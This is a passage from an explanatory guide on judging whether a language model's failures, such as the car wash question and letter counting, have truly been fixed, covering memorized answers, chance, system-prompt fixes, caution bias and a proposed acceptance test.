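A well-documented result for a closed model remains valid as a statement about the past. Wunderlich can still say that GPT-5.1 chose "walk" in all ten runs in February 2026, through an API with no system prompt. Others can check the saved replies and dispute the marking, but they can't find out whether GPT-5.1 would have passed with more reasoning or a different errand unless somebody tested this at the time.

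A result from a retired model is not direct evidence about its successor. A tester can try the same prompt on the successor, but should report this as a new measurement with its own date and number of runs. If a provider has announced a model's retirement date, testers have to finish any remaining control prompts and repeat runs before then.

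## Judging whether a failure has been fixed

After an update or a change of prompt, a model may start to answer a question it used to get wrong. It may have gained the missing skill, but it may also have memorized the answer to that one question or become more likely to give the same kind of answer to every question.

A failure can also seem fixed by chance. Suppose a model fails each of 100 prompts in 20% of runs. A tester who runs every prompt once and keeps the failures will have about 20 prompts. If the tester then adds a useless instruction and runs those 20 again, about 16 will pass, so the instruction will seem to have fixed 80% of the failures. Testers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the failed prompts both with and without the change.

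### Repairing the car wash error with a prompt

Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six system prompts. Some prompts included STAR, a four-step method for answering interview questions (Situation, Task, Action, Result). Some included a profile of the user, which mentioned that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway.

| System prompt | Correct runs out of 20 |
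|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role (an expert adviser) | 0 |
| Role and user profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, user profile and background notes | 20 |

STAR helped much more than the profile, although the profile supplied the car's location and STAR supplied no facts. Jo attributes this to the Task step making the model write down the goal before it recommends anything. In all 17 correct replies with STAR alone, the Task sentence was mainly about the car, and in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits the explanation, though a model already likely to answer "drive" might also be more likely to write a Task sentence about the car.

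Jo credits the profile with a further 10 percentage points and the notes with another 5, but these gains are only two runs and one run out of 20. Even the gap between 17 and 20 correct runs would arise by chance about 23% of the time.

After each wrong answer, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without STAR, the model then corrected itself at least 95% of the time. These corrections don't show that the failure has been fixed, because the follow-up question points out the error.

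### The same instructions in a real product

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested whether STAR still works inside a longer prompt. With thinking off and only the short role and STAR prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 runs. Jo's interview-coaching app, InterviewMate, has the same four steps in a system prompt of more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

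The 100 clean runs put the failure rate for that setup below 3%, at 95% confidence. They don't show how much STAR contributed, because Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without it.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which supposedly make the model give its conclusion before reasoning. One reply in a separate manual test did begin "Short answer: Walk", go through the four steps and end by telling the user to drive. But late reasoning can't explain most of the failures. If the model usually reasoned well but too late, its replies should at least mention that the car has to be there. Jo's scoring program found that mention in none of the 20 replies with the first profile and in only seven of the 20 with the second.

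The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Removing one instruction at a time would show which instructions caused the failures. The short prompt's perfect score did not carry over to the product. Jo corrected the first study's suggestion that its results had validated InterviewMate's design.

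### When a fix makes the model more cautious

In both of Jo's studies, the right answer was always "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored 100%.

Suppose a model's score for "walk" is 2 higher than its score for "drive" when the user wants to wash a car, and 4 higher when the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. One fix shifts the balance 5 points towards "drive" for both errands, while another does so only when the car has to be at the car wash.

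| | Says "drive" to wash the car (right) | Says "drive" to buy a gift card (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| Shift on both errands | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| Shift on the car wash errand only | 95% | 2% | 93 points |

A tester who asks only about washing the car can't tell the two fixes apart. The last column is selectivity, which Li and colleagues measure with the matched pairs in CORE-100. They used it to score three short instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps and resources.

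Only one of these 12 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, an instruction to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. The same instruction, which resembles STAR's Task step, lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, but that drop was not statistically significant after the correction. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

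The researchers separately analysed a fourth instruction, to imagine that the most conspicuous resource or place was unavailable. When the constraint was absent, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action in about 43% of runs with this instruction, up from 12% without it. Its accuracy hardly changed when the constraint applied, so a test without the matched constraint-free versions would not have shown that the instruction did harm.

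Instructing the models to list the conditions had seemed to work on HOB, the researchers' earlier set of 500 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model answered correctly in all ten runs, with and without the instruction.

| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 → 74.8 | 71.8 → 82.4 | 58.9 → 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2 → 57.8 | 66.9 → 57.0 | 28.4 → 58.2 |
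| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 → 74.8 | 84.5 → 84.5 | 60.3 → 61.7 |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose even though it got worse at noticing constraints, the skill the instruction was supposed to improve. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so its HOB scores show no sign of a bias towards caution. But on the matched pairs, the instruction made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious action 4.9 points more often when the constraint was absent and only 0.4 points more often when it applied. Its selectivity fell by 0.044, which was not significant after correction.

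Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to GPT-5.4 already being near the maximum. But it still missed the constraint in 8.4% of runs, nearly all of them on presence constraints like the one in the car wash prompt. The instruction fixed only about one in 20 of these misses. The two sets also differ in format and scoring, so Li and colleagues can't say why the results disagree.

Wu and colleagues report that three short instructions greatly reduced failures on SaliTrap in the two models they tested. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so the test can't show whether the instructions also made the models reject plans that would work. One of the three even included a warning that the request might be infeasible. The researchers also point out that a net gain is the share of tasks repaired minus the share newly broken. A fix with a gain of ten points could have repaired 10% of the tasks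 and broken none, or repaired 25% and broken 15%.

### Signs of a memorized answer

Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" after the release of GPT-5.2. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that this error and the car wash question had both been fixed. TechRadar's reporter tried both with GPT-5.5, which gave the right number for "strawberry" but counted two r's in "cranberry" and advised walking to the car wash. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that both fixes worked, but that ChatGPT repeatedly found only one r in "cranberry".

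In these tests, ChatGPT correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but failed on another word with the same number of r's. The tests don't show why, and although both outlets suggest that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answers, neither could confirm it. OpenAI may instead have trained the model on the famous questions, or the model may have learned the answers from the many web pages that discuss them. Similarly, a small model fine-tuned on the Alice riddle learned to answer the original question but still failed a closely related one.

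The reporters' opposite results on the car wash question don't settle whether that fix was real. Neither article specifies whether thinking was on, and GPT-5.5 had passed one version of the question with thinking on and failed it with thinking off.

A tester can check for a memorized count by misspelling the word. "Strawbery" has two r's, so a model that answers "three" is probably repeating the count for the usual spelling. The prompt should include a note that the spelling is deliberate, because the model might otherwise correct it. Sometimes a response shows that the question is familiar. When TechRadar's reporter asked Grok about the car wash, its correct answer included the remark that "this question has become a popular test".

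Stored answers to viral prompts can't explain every improvement. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for Humanity's First Exam and found that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, rarely made a mistake on tasks such as sorting lists and editing strings.

### Where the developer made the change

Some fixes are instructions in an app's system prompt. An article from the publisher O'Reilly quotes a version of Claude's prompt that told the model to number each letter before giving a count. It also told the model to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, to check that the puzzle was not a new variant. The article calls these instructions hotfixes, but they describe a method rather than an answer, so they could also help the model count the letters in "cranberry". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, changes to the prompts in its apps do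 not apply to the API. A failure can therefore disappear from the app but remain in other companies' products that use the same model.

OpenAI says it went further in fixing a quirk of style. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026) reports that the company first banned talk of goblins in its coding agent's system prompt. OpenAI later explained that training for a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures, and that the habit had spread beyond that personality. It removed the reward and filtered the training data. Changes in training can have unintended effects, so a fix made there needs to be checked on unrelated tasks.

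### Code and search

Running code reliably fixes failures on questions with an exact procedure, such as counting letters. In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked ChatGPT to write and run a program that counts the r's in "strrawberries", and ChatGPT correctly found four. In the same thread, GPT-4o was asked for the number of o's in "coconutocean" without being asked to run code, and it answered four, although there are three.

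Whether the failure is gone therefore depends on how often the model decides to use the tool. If it uses the tool in a share u of runs, with accuracy t when it does and b when it doesn't, its overall accuracy is

ut + (1 − u)b.

If a model runs code 80% of the time, and is right 99% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't, it is right only about 87% of the time overall. Whether a model runs code can also depend on the product. The United Nations University found that GPT-5 solved a school mathematics problem by running Python in one mode but got a different result in another, perhaps because the two modes used different models.

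Code can't help with the car wash question, because a program that compares travel times would still give the wrong answer. A model that treats the answer as obvious is also unlikely to search the web for it. If it does search, it may copy a published answer, so the tester should use a new errand. Code may also fail on a glitch token, because a model that can't copy a string may pass the wrong one to the program.

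### An acceptance test

*Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, a blog post, describes a useful routine for developing a system prompt. The developer collects messages the model fails on, finds a prompt that fixes them, looks for messages that the new prompt makes worse, and adds those to the tests. The acceptance test below extends this routine to any kind of fix. The tester should set the test's numbers in advance and run the old setup alongside the new one.

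| Check | What to run | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59 runs | No failures |
| Unseen variants | 100 new prompts of the same type, one run each | At most one failure |
| Matched pairs | 100 pairs, seven runs of each version | Selectivity is clearly higher than before, with no rise in cautious answers when the constraint is absent |
| Real conditions | The first three checks again, with the user's system prompt, tools and reasoning effort | The same results |
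| Unrelated tasks | 200 ordinary prompts on the old and new setups | No significant excess of newly wrong answers over newly right ones |

Passing either of the first two checks puts the failure rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. For the second check, this applies to new prompts of the same type, if the 100 prompts are a fair sample of that type. Someone with only a chat app can start with ten variants. If a model has only memorized the famous answer and fails half of all variants, its chance of passing all ten is about 0.1%.

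The matched pairs take the most work, but a small set of them can only detect large changes. With 100 pairs and seven runs of each version, the margins of error in Li and colleagues' planned comparisons were still about 3 to 7 percentage points.

For failures without a hidden constraint, the matched prompt is one that a crude fix would make the model get wrong. A model that has learned to say there is no seahorse emoji should still say there is an octopus emoji. If the model originally failed on an altered riddle, the matched prompt is the traditional version, to which it should still give the traditional answer.

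The unrelated prompts should be a random sample of what users ask, including some that the old setup gets wrong. If the tester keeps only prompts that the old setup passed, a few will fail on the next run by chance and look like damage from the fix. With a random sample, an unchanged model should lose about as many right answers as it gains. If 12 answers become wrong and three become right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3.5% of the time.

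### What counts as fixed

A failure counts as fixed if the new setup passes all five checks, and that conclusion applies only to the model version and conditions tested. The 5% limit is a reasonable default for a chat assistant whose user can spot an occasional error. At that limit, a company that answers 1,000 such questions a day could still give up to 50 wrong answers. It may want a 1% limit, which requires 299 runs without an error instead of 59.

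If only the original prompt passes, the developer has fixed only that prompt. If the variants pass but the model now gives the cautious answer even when the constraint is absent, the fix has swapped one error for another. That may be worth accepting, since driving unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than arriving at the car wash without the car, but the developer should describe it as a bias towards caution. If the failure disappears only with thinking or code execution turned on, the fix helps only users who have that setting on.

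Each new model version needs another test, because an instruction that helped the old version may be useless or harmful in the new one. If the earlier variants have been published, the tester should write new ones.
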